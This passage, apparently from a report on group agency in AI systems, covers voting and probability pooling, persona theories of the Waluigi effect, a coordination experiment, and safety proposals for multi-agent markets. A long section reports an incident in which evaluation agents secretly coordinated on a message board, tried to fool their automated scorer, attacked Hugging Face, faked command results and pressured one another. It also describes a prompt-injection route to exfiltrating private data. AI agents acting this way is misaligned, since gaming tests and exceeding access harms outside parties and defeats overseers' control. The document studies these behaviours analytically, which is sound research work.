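The same argument works for any larger odd number of models. With five, for example, two could accept both premises, one only the first, one only the second, and one neither. With an even number, the rule fails whenever a vote is tied, because the statement and its denial get the same number of votes.

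Majority voting has a similar problem with preferences. Suppose one model ranks three suppliers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Although each member's preferences are transitive, a merchant could therefore pump the group for money, as with the academic in the 1955 example. A group in which every member has a veto avoids this. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004), a sequel with the same main title as the earlier paper, compares their theorem with established results about preferences.

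### Ways out of the theorem

A group can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions, usually systematicity. If the group votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results, it places the order in the example even though two of the three models would vote against it. If it votes only on the conclusion, it doesn't place the order, but it has no collective position on the premises that would explain why.

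Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose each model judges each premise correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. When the ink fits and the supplier is reliable, voting on the premises leads to an order 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 70% of the time. When only one premise is true, voting on the premises leads to a mistaken order 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises also gives models an incentive to misreport their judgments. Model 2 opposes the order and can block it by falsely answering that the ink doesn't fit.

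Another possibility is to rely on the members' views being similar in structure. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proved that majority voting is consistent if the members can be ordered in a line so that, for every question, all the yes votes are on one side and all the no votes on the other. With an odd number of members, the group's answers are then those of the member in the middle. No order works for the votes in the table, because each of the three models is alone in one of its answers and would have to be at one of the two ends. If model 3 had answered no to everything, the order 1, 2, 3 would work and the group would agree with model 2. Models that interpret the evidence the same way and differ only in how much of it they need before saying yes would always fit in a line, but models with different areas of expertise may not.

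The group could also give up anonymity and adopt one model's answers to every question, but this would make the other two models pointless. Or it could give up completeness and accept only what all three models accept. In the example, the group would reach no judgment on any of the three questions, much as the pizza committee had no preference between mushroom and anchovy.

A slightly lower threshold can bring the inconsistency back. Suppose ten models look for the one faulty file among ten, and each suspects a different file. If 90% agreement is enough, the group clears every file while also accepting that one of them is faulty. This resembles the lottery paradox, where it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose but not that they all will. Douven and Romeijn use work on that paradox to prove a related theorem in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*. The theorem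 also covers rules under which the group's answer to one question may depend on the votes on another, but it makes different assumptions about the questions and about which views the members can hold. It therefore limits what a group gains by giving up systematicity, but it doesn't rule out voting on the premises.

### When a decision belongs to the group

These rules matter for agency because a group can't act sensibly on contradictory judgements. List and Pettit later argued that a group is an agent in its own right if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process and act on them. The members need not share the group's beliefs or desires. If the three models vote on the premises, the group may meet this standard. Its decision to order follows from its judgements, although most of its members would have decided otherwise.

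*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) places this view in a longer debate about corporations. Peter French argued that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules turn the intentions of individuals into a corporate decision. Virginia Held similarly argued that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible, unlike a random collection of people. Manuel Velasquez objected that a group's actions always originate in its members, and that a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense because it has no conscious mind.

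Velasquez may be right about responsibility, but his objection matters little to someone who only wants to predict what the group will do. They can predict the ink order better by treating the group as if it had intentions than by looking at the average model's opinion. But they do need to know which rule the group uses, because the same three models would refuse the order if they voted on the conclusion.

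### Five countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to compare how well different voting rules turn a population into an agent. It has five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. If country c emits q_c and all the countries together emit Q, citizen i of that country has the utility

U = a·q_c − b·q_c² − d·Q².

The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The first term is the benefit of the country's own pollution, the second makes additional pollution less and less worthwhile, and the third is the harm from the world's total pollution. The researchers then intervened on the citizens' preferences by lowering a, as a tax or a campaign might.

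The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form and its own numbers A, B and D. Only two ratios affect its choice, α = A/B and δ = D/B. In equilibrium, where no country gains by changing its pollution alone,

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c·Q, and Q = ½Σα_c / (1 + Σδ_c).

For example, if there are only two countries and both have α = 4 and δ = 0.5, each emits 1 unit. If a tax lowers the first country's α to 2, its emissions fall to 0.25 and the other country's rise to 1.25, because the total is lower and an extra unit now does less harm.

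Jørgensen and colleagues estimated each country's δ by changing preferences in the other countries and recording how that country responded. They then trained a neural network to convert the 1,000 individual interventions into five values of α. They tested the network on 500 new interventions, against a baseline that predicts the usual level of pollution whatever the intervention. The table shows the sum of the average errors for the five countries.

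| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent-per-country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their utilities, and payments make truthful reporting each citizen's best option. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximises their total utility. This total has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the country is exactly an agent, and the remaining error comes from the network. The payments also provide a common unit, which answers Wentworth's objection that adding up utilities is arbitrary. Jørgensen and colleagues concede that the rule is unrealistic.

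Under the median vote, the country adopts the middle of its citizens' preferred levels. This works almost as well but has no exact formula. The median citizen can change as the world's pollution changes, so the country may follow different citizens' preferences at different pollution levels.

### Why the random dictator fails

Under the third rule, each country draws one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences. The network's inputs include the interventions but not who was drawn, so the same input can lead to very different pollution. Under the simulation's settings, the ratio a/b can be more than three times as high for one citizen as for another in the same country, while an intervention lowers a citizen's a by at most 29%. The draw therefore affects pollution much more than the intervention does. The network also had about as many inputs as training examples, so it probably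 fitted random variation from the draws, which would explain why it did worse than a constant guess.

But once the draw has taken place, each country behaves exactly like an agent with its dictator's utility, so a model that included the dictators' identities could predict pollution perfectly. The result therefore shows that no single fixed goal explains these countries' behaviour over time, though each can still have a goal on a given day. Similarly, if a company let a randomly chosen program make its purchasing decisions each morning, no single fixed goal would explain its purchases over time.

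### What a good fit can prove

The two low errors are weaker evidence than they look, because the network is free to choose α. Rearranging the equilibrium formula gives

α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c·Q),

so for any pollution levels at all, some values of α make them an equilibrium. Suppose two countries with δ = 0.5 set their pollution by a formula that has nothing to do with anyone's welfare, and end up emitting 3 and 1. With α at 10 and 6, the simple model reproduces these figures exactly. Since the network receives the interventions on every citizen of every country, it can choose new values of α each time to fit whatever the countries do. This is a particular case of the danger that an unrestricted translation will make a causal abstraction appear to hold.

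A low error shows that the interventions predict pollution, but showing that the countries are agents requires a separate argument. That argument exists for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, where the network's values of α were also close to the true ones. The median vote has no true values of α to compare with the network's.

A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens. If preferences changed only abroad, α would stay the same, and the model would have to predict the country's reaction from δ alone. A country that was responding to the total would pass, but one that followed an arbitrary formula usually wouldn't. An engineer could test a group of AI programs the same way, by fitting its supposed goal in one set of conditions and checking whether that same goal predicts its behaviour in another.

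### Linear and logarithmic pools

Some groups combine probabilities instead of votes. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each agent by a probability distribution over outcomes and ask when every agent would gain by joining a group. If member i gives outcome o the probability Pᵢ(o) and has weight βᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, the two standard ways of combining the members are

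linear pool: P(o) = Σ βᵢ Pᵢ(o)

logarithmic pool: P(o) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The linear pool is an ordinary average. It is also what results from drawing a member at random and following that member's distribution, so it works like the random dictator. The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities together. It is equivalent to treating the logarithm of each member's probabilities as a utility and averaging those utilities, which makes it closer to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. A member that gives an outcome zero probability vetoes it in a logarithmic pool but not in a linear one.

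Whether a member gains depends on what counts as its welfare. Lee and colleagues use log Pᵢ(o), so a member is better off when something happens that it considered likely. Its gain from joining is

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

Both sums use the score of the member's own distribution. They differ only in whether the outcomes come from the member or the pool. The formula doesn't use what happens in the outside world.

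### When every member gains

With two outcomes, the members can't all gain. Suppose a member gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x. The formula then reduces to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ)),

which means that a member gains only if the pool is more confident than it is in the outcome it already favours. With two members, x always lies between their probabilities. If one is 90% sure that a delivery will be on time and the other 60%, the logarithmic pool gives 79%. The less confident member gains about 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits), but the other loses 0.25. If they favour different outcomes, both lose. A member at exactly 50% neither gains nor loses, but the other one loses.

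Linear pools can't benefit every member, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different distributions always produces more uncertainty than the members have on average, but a member gains only if the pool is more concentrated on the outcomes that member considers likely. Lee and colleagues show that the weighted sum of the members' gains is therefore negative, so at least one member loses.

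A logarithmic pool with three outcomes can benefit every member. In the following example, two programs with equal weights forecast whether a delivery will be on time, late or lost.

| | On time | Late | Lost | Gain for each member (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 | |
| Second program | 0.900 | 0.030 | 0.070 | |
| Linear pool | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 | −0.017 |
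| Logarithmic pool | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 | +0.006 |

The programs agree about the first outcome and disagree about the others. Multiplying probabilities penalises disagreement, so the pool moves a little probability from the two unlikely outcomes to the one that both favour. Each program gains slightly more from this than it loses from the pool giving "late" and "lost" equal probability. Lee and colleagues prove that groups of any size can gain in this way. Their construction uses members that are nearly certain of the same outcome and each give a small probability to a different alternative.

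Whether members benefit from pooling seems to depend mostly on whether they agree about which outcome is most likely. If there are three outcomes, and two members are each 90% sure of a different one and divide the remaining 10% equally between the other two, both lose from pooling, whatever their weights. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, for a group of any size, there are members that no choice of weights can satisfy.

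They also say that members can't all gain if they differ only slightly from the pool, but this seems too strong. If the two programs' forecasts are (0.900, 0.055, 0.045) and (0.900, 0.045, 0.055), both forecasts are very close to their logarithmic pool, but each program still gains about 0.0003 nats. Moving the forecasts closer together makes the gain smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

### A gain that isn't accuracy

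This definition of welfare suits forecasters poorly. If the first program's forecast is correct, the logarithmic pool's forecast should score about 0.009 nats worse on average than the program's own. The program counts as better off only because the pool gives a higher probability to the outcome the program rates most likely. By this measure, the program would gain most, about 0.28 nats, from a pool that was certain the delivery would be on time, even though the program's own forecast gives a 10% chance that it won't be.

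Lee and colleagues intend the distributions to represent goals as well as beliefs. They borrow from active inference, a theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it wants and acts to bring them about. On this reading, a group benefits its members if it makes their favourite outcome more likely. But a member whose utility is log Pᵢ could gain more by acting alone and always choosing its favourite. The theorem compares the pool only with what the member currently does, which may be far from the best it could do.

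The impossibility for two outcomes also depends on this definition. Lee and colleagues give a separate construction in which members may want a different outcome from the one they expect. For example, one program might give supplier A a 90% chance of winning a contract but hope for supplier B, while another gives B a 90% chance and hopes for A. A logarithmic pool with equal weights gives each supplier 50%, so each program's preferred outcome gets five times the probability that program gave it. An engineer who wants to know whether AI programs would willingly stay in a group therefore has to find out what they want, and can't infer it from their forecasts.

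### Personas inside a language model

Lee and colleagues apply the theory mainly to the inside of a single language model. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the scores are a sum of contributions, the resulting distribution is exactly a logarithmic pool. The members of this pool might be personas, such as a helpful assistant and a hostile one, that the model learned from different kinds of text.

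The mathematics of this step is sound, but it doesn't identify the personas. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities is the logarithmic pool of any number of different members. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is an equal pool of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and roughly (0.77, 0.18, 0.05). Almost any other first member would also work with a suitable second one. Requiring every member to gain rules out some of these decompositions, but the theory doesn't determine which one the network uses. Even if a member gains, its own parts may not, so whether every member gains can depend on how finely someone divides the model.

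The choice of welfare is also less natural than it seems. Lee and colleagues justify it on the grounds that training maximises the log probability of text. But that text comes from the training data, while their welfare formula uses outcomes drawn from the pool. Training does not reward a model for producing output to which a particular persona assigns high probability. The analysis also covers one token at a time, although a persona's behaviour spans a whole conversation. Pooling two personas token by token generally gives different probabilities for a complete answer than pooling their distributions over complete answers.

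The main application is to the Waluigi effect, the observation that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to get the opposite behaviour out of it. The name comes from Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues suppose that training gives the helpful persona, Luigi, more weight while the model's overall distribution stays nearly the same. Something must then offset Luigi's greater influence, and they argue that it is an opposing persona.

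The general inequality in their theorem also allows a different helpful persona to lose weight. If a model has two polite personas with nearly identical habits, training could move weight from one to the other without strengthening anything hostile. The theorem excludes this in a special case, where there is a single hostile persona and no other persona loses weight. But the weights must add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight in this case, the hostile persona must lose some and can't cancel Luigi out. The special case therefore never occurs when the overall change is as small as the theorem requires.

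The assumption that the distribution stays nearly unchanged is also questionable. Developers often penalise large changes during training to preserve a model's abilities, but safety training aims to change how the model responds to harmful requests. If the distribution can change for those requests, nothing needs to cancel out Luigi.

A second theorem shows that bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes by more than reinforcing Luigi alone, for the same small change to the model. The advantage seems to come from having one more direction in which to adjust the model. The theorem doesn't account for the risk of making the model easier to turn hostile before the suppression works.

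Lee and colleagues say that "persona" is a heuristic name for a component of their model, which may not correspond to anything a person could recognise or find in a network. Their results are best treated as a source of hypotheses to test. For example, a developer could measure how easily prompts bring out hostile behaviour before and after safety training, while varying the limit on how far training may move the model from its original distribution. If the explanation is right, hostile behaviour should become easier to bring out mainly when the limit is tight.

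## Groups of language-model agents, in an experiment and in an incident

Many groups of language-model agents have no voting rule that would show how they reach decisions, so an observer has to work out from the members' behaviour whether they are coordinating at all. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tried to do this in a game where the members can't communicate.

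Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't know the other agents' guesses or how many other agents there are. Human groups can reliably solve this game by settling into different roles.

A single player would do well to guess the middle of the remaining range each time, but this fails if everyone does it. Suppose the hidden number is 87 and there are ten agents. If they all guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low, and if they all guess 9, it is 90, which is too high. The group could win if seven guessed 9 and three guessed 8, but all the agents get the same feedback, so none has a particular reason to stay at 8.

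Riedl ran 200 groups of agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with each of three prompts. All three prompts told the agents to start from the middle of the range. The plain prompt added nothing else. The second gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third gave the agents personas and told them to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them.

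### Information that only the group has

Riedl's measures separate information members share from information they have only jointly. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a light comes on if the results match. One result alone gives no information about the light, but the two together determine it, so the coins have 1 bit of synergy. If both people instead watch the same coin, and the light comes on for heads, each has the whole bit, so the information is redundant.

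For members i and j, Riedl divides the information that their current guesses give about their next guesses, T, into four parts:

I(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; T) = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + R + S.

Here I(X; T) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about T. Uᵢ is the information that only member i's guess provides, and Uⱼ is the information that only member j's guess provides. R is the redundant information, which either guess provides alone, and S is the synergy.

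Another measure covers the whole group. If V is the difference between the group's total and the hidden number, the score is

E = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next).

A positive score means the current total predicts the next total better than the members' separate contributions can explain. Redundancy lowers the score, so a negative score doesn't rule out synergy. If ten agents always make the same guess, and each guess gives 1 bit of information about the next total, the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

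Neither measure involves a goal. The two coins have synergy even though nobody is trying to control the light, and Riedl points out that similar structure arises in systems as simple as a spreading contagion.

### What the prompts changed

The groups were about equally successful with all three prompts. To look for coordination, Riedl compared each group's scores with scores for the same guesses in a shuffled order. This gives a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high if there were no real coordination. On the whole-group measure, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. Yet combining the p-values of all 600 groups gave an overall p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Slight tendencies in many groups can produce such a result, but it can't identify any particular group as coordinated, and it is valid only if shuffling is a fair comparison.

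More groups passed the test for synergy between pairs. However, the results for the three prompts depend heavily on how Riedl processed the guesses. He sorted them into two levels, low and high, for the first row of the table, and into three levels for the other two rows.

| Pair synergy | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with a p-value below 0.05 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
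| p-value with straight-line trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| p-value against simulated agents that don't coordinate | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The instruction to think about others seems to reduce synergy in the first two rows, but in the last row it is the only prompt that produces any. Riedl prefers the last comparison because the simulated agents follow the feedback independently, and attributes the high p-value in the row above to sparse data. This defence is reasonable, but the finding reverses with the choice of baseline, so it needs to be repeated.

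The third prompt had a clearer effect on predictability. With it, the guesses of three members predicted the group's next error, whereas with the other two prompts they predicted almost nothing. But the three members' guesses predicted the error only slightly better than those of the best pair. Riedl attributes this to the agents responding to their common feedback instead of to one another, which makes them predictable but mostly redundant. Personas also made lasting differences between members more common, and the instruction to think about others made them more common still.

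Groups with both synergy and redundancy did better, but neither alone predicted success. The evidence that the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Riedl's evidence that prompts change how agents coordinate is therefore stronger than the evidence that this coordination helps them succeed.

Of four other models tested, the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, won at most 14% of its games with any prompt, and only 5.5% when told to think about others. The three larger models won between 51% and 75%. One of these, Qwen3, sometimes kept reasoning in circles without stopping. An agent might learn that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, and fail to see that the others had changed their guesses in between. Riedl had to tell these agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

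All of this comes from one game, and Riedl did not test whether a group does better than a single agent. The agents also could not message each other, which is how most teams of language-model agents coordinate.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, a much larger group formed by accident. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit particular security flaws in software, with some safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone, but many of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service.

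Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the records and found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

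Perhaps 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to complete as instructed. The board began when an agent with one of these tasks asked the others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject these answers. Hundreds of agents therefore started looking for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

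The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't read their records, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The agents had passed this false belief on to one another, and days of organised work, including the attack, depended on it.

Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day.

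### Roles, rules and sacrifices

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave its notes to this successor, which then handed out hundreds of jobs, about 10% of all assignments on the board while the successor was active. The agents that accepted these jobs often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with the successor. But the successor didn't control the whole board. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the successor lost interest when the attack didn't turn up what it was looking for.

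The agents also developed rules. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared resources, and named an owner for many of them. Some conventions took more than one attempt to catch on. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main board was too crowded. Others copied it, and one later mailbox collected 124 entries. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

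These rules sometimes worked well. One team had a shared file that only its owner was supposed to replace. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't respond, another member looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent didn't email the owner of a private dataset because a second agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate a person. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead.

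Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Recruiters looked for volunteers who had nearly used up their budgets. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to take part, then tried to delay. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A's score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A seems to have gone through with the experiment.

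Much of this account depends on AI analysis. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them about agents like itself. About 7% of the transcripts also contain command results that the agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

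### One goal or many similar goals

Wijk and colleagues did not try to establish whether the group was an agent. The tests below are original to this report and apply the definitions given earlier to Wijk and colleagues' evidence.

On the behavioural definition, the group was an agent if attributing a goal to it helps to predict what it did. The goal of fooling the scorer predicts a lot. When one agent made the first breakthrough against Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. But agents that were each trying only to pass their own tasks would have done the same, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. Members acting for the group against their own interests would be better evidence of a group goal.

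Some agents volunteered to make sacrifices for the group, but many of them thought they had already failed. One agent suggested that agents leave a program running when they submitted their answers, to report back on the scorer. It then deleted its own program minutes before submitting, because the program might have endangered its task. Another agent agreed to end its run with a very large budget left, but reasoned that its chances were probably close to zero anyway.

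Counting refusals would help to settle this. Suppose recruiters ask 50 agents with good prospects in their own tasks and 50 with none. If 45 of the agents without prospects volunteer but only 5 of the others do, concern for their own tasks explains most of the pattern. If 45 in each group volunteer, it doesn't, but each agent might still only want to help its peers. Sharing a goal doesn't make them a single agent, as with the human and the robot that have the same utility. Wijk and colleagues describe individual cases but don't give these counts.

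### Changing what the agents know

The causal definition requires a one-agent model to predict how the group would respond to changes in the mechanisms around it. The group seemed to adapt when, after one agent's run ended permanently during an experiment, other agents warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. But a model with frozen weights could respond to that warning without any change in its policy. As with the team that ordered ink, whether the group counts as adapting depends on whether the causal diagram includes the messages as inputs.

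A proper test would repeat the evaluation and change what the agents know. If they learned that nobody would read their records, a group whose goal was a passing score should submit its answers and abandon the attack. Agents that cared only about their own scores would do the same, so to distinguish the two cases, researchers could also tell some agents that their own scores were already final. Those agents should then stop contributing if they were working only for themselves, but continue if they were parts of a collective agent. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run experiments like these because they had no access to the research model that drove the incident.

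Two accidental changes provide some evidence. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the service that agents had used for an earlier message board, which erased the messages. New agents had a board running again within about two days, so its return is unlikely to have been caused by a continuing group with its own memory. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time, probably because of an outside process. Activity fell sharply, perhaps because the group lost its coordinators or simply because fewer agents were left. Comparing messages per remaining agent before and after would be a first step towards telling these explanations apart.

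### The whole board and its teams

List and Pettit require a group agent to have beliefs, aims and the capacity to act on them, and the board had something like all three. Its messages contained shared findings, its assignments set out aims, and its members corrected one another. For example, when some agents' computing environments unexpectedly restarted, a few agents blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported restarts without any shortage, and the explanation lost support.

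But no procedure determined what the whole board believed or had decided. Agents could ignore a HOLD, and two teams could act on opposite views. The team that restored its missing file was closer to a group agent, because it had an owner, a precedent for replacing an absent owner and a way to object. List and Pettit's conditions therefore fit some of the teams better than they fit the board.

In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) also concludes that the group fell short of corporate agency, but thinks it was more than a collection of individuals. He distinguishes the message board, which only stored messages, from what he calls the Board, the social order the agents created by using it. Nobody designed the Board, yet it outlasted individual members, gave them different roles and influenced their decisions. Before its experiment, KAM1196A reasoned, "We should obey collective."

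Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence. The members of a group create an order together, then experience it as an authority outside themselves, as people do when they join a queue. He does not consider the Board a corporate agent because its membership kept changing, it had no unified way of making decisions, and no institution could hold it responsible.

Grinbaum also warns against telling the story too neatly. News reports described a swarm, a hive mind and a government. He compares these descriptions with the *Book of the Watchers*, an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon, uniting their separate intentions into one undertaking in a single scene. No agent on the board is known to have proposed anything similar, and the first message was only a request for help. Blaming the Board may also distract people from the responsibility of those who built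 and supervised the agents.

Grinbaum's account fits KAM1196A well, but a few striking quotations don't show how common such reasoning was. An AI classifier tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and only 21 as interested in helping peers or the collective. An agent could have several tags, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the tags carefully. Grinbaum grants that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

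### An account without a group agent

One of the investigators published a personal essay about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader of a reposted copy suggested, as a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that.

OpenAI's history of the message boards supports this. On 12 May, during training, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to add their own. The agents that started the July board came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board was in use, so they may have learned during training that looking for other agents is useful. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate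 in certain cases, which could explain why many accepted assignments so readily.

I think this best explains how the group formed, because it accounts for why a new board appeared so soon after OpenAI erased the old one. It explains less of what individual agents did later. KAM1196A's decision is hard to understand without the promise it had made and the pressure from another agent, but promises and pressure can influence separate agents without making them a single agent.

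The most useful comparison would be with agents that never found the board. OpenAI chose nearly all the transcripts it shared with the investigators by searching for agents that had used the board, so the transcripts can't show how often agents that hadn't found it tried similar attacks when given impossible tasks. If those agents tried them just as often, the board mainly made agents more capable, but if they rarely did, it probably also changed what agents were willing to do.

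### Whether the group's goal was a natural latent

Even if the group wasn't an agent, its members might have shared a goal that was a natural latent. The goal would be a natural latent if an observer could infer it from any one member's behaviour, and if the members' behaviour was independent once the goal was known. This section's question about natural latents is also original.

A group can satisfy both conditions and still be bad at its task. Suppose all ten agents in Riedl's game always guess the middle of the remaining range. That midpoint is a perfect natural latent, because any one guess reveals it and it determines all the others. But the group can win only if the hidden number is a multiple of ten.

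The conditions are hard to test for the agents on the message board, because a latent variable has to be able to take different values and the incident provides only one group. But the group's main project did change over time. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the breakthrough against Hugging Face has or hasn't happened, and sees only whether one agent is taking part in the attack. If 20% of agents take part before the breakthrough and 90% after it, this observation leaves, on average, about 0.60 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. One agent's participation is a poor guide to the group's project. That agent's full transcript would probably reveal far more.

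Mediation fails more clearly, because the group's project doesn't explain everything the members had in common. Agents copied one another's mailboxes and carried out specific assignments, and most were copies of one model with the same habits from training. A latent that included the model and everything on the board would explain much more of this dependence. But it wouldn't be redundant, because no single member's behaviour would reveal all of that.

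Condensation fits better because it allows many latents that each apply to some of the parts. One latent could represent the aim of fooling the scorer, which most members shared, while others could represent the plans of particular teams. To measure the errors, researchers would need many groups with different goals and a complete record of what each agent read and did. The existing transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. Some messages also went through other services.

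Someone who sees only part of a group's activity may not recognise the larger project. On 27 June, almost two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to agents using the internal service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

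## AI agents of different owners trading with one another

OpenAI could have stopped every agent in the July 2026 incident because it was running all of them. In a market where one company's AI agents buy from another company's, nobody can do that, because each owner can switch off only its own agents. No owner can see what all the others are doing, either.

Parts of such a market already exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes programs that negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Since January 2026, some Australian bank customers have been able to let an AI agent pay for purchases with their cards.

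### Proposals for AI made of many limited parts

Some researchers think advanced AI is more likely to come from many limited agents than from one very capable agent, or that it would be safer that way. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites Eric Drexler's 2019 model of comprehensive AI services as a precedent. Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from coordinating many task-specific services, such as translation, circuit design and medical diagnosis, than from a single agent.

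Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so companies will use cheaper specialists and pass work between them. The resulting network might be able to do everything a person can, although none of its members could do so alone. They call such a network a patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence). The argument weakens as single models become more general, but specialists may still be cheaper.

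*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by largely the same team at Google DeepMind, describes how the members might trade. Suppose two people's assistants want the same holiday flat for the same week. One assistant gives up the flat in exchange for virtual currency from the other, then spends it on something its user cares about more. The paper's main concern is permeability, or how easily events in the agents' market affect the human economy. Automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices in the flash crash of 2010. A highly permeable market of AI agents could spread a similar crash much further. Permeability depends on what everyone connects to the market, so no single company or government controls it.

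*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of defence: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade in a closed environment, and people would check their outputs before they affected the real world. This plan is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which accepts that a completely closed market would be useless and that agents often act too fast for people to supervise.

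The layers also protect well only if they tend to fail at different times, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each of the four layers independently misses 10% of dangerous events, only 1 in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if the agents and the monitoring programs are copies of one model, and share a blind spot that lets 1% of dangerous events past every layer, about a hundred times as many get through.

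In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose deliberately limiting each agent. For instance, no single agent in a company's assistant should be able to do all three of the following: read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. Such an agent could follow a malicious page's instructions to send the data away. They accept that these limits reduce general capability for the same computing power, and they don't claim that a system of limited agents is best for every task.

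### Services that combine into a group agent

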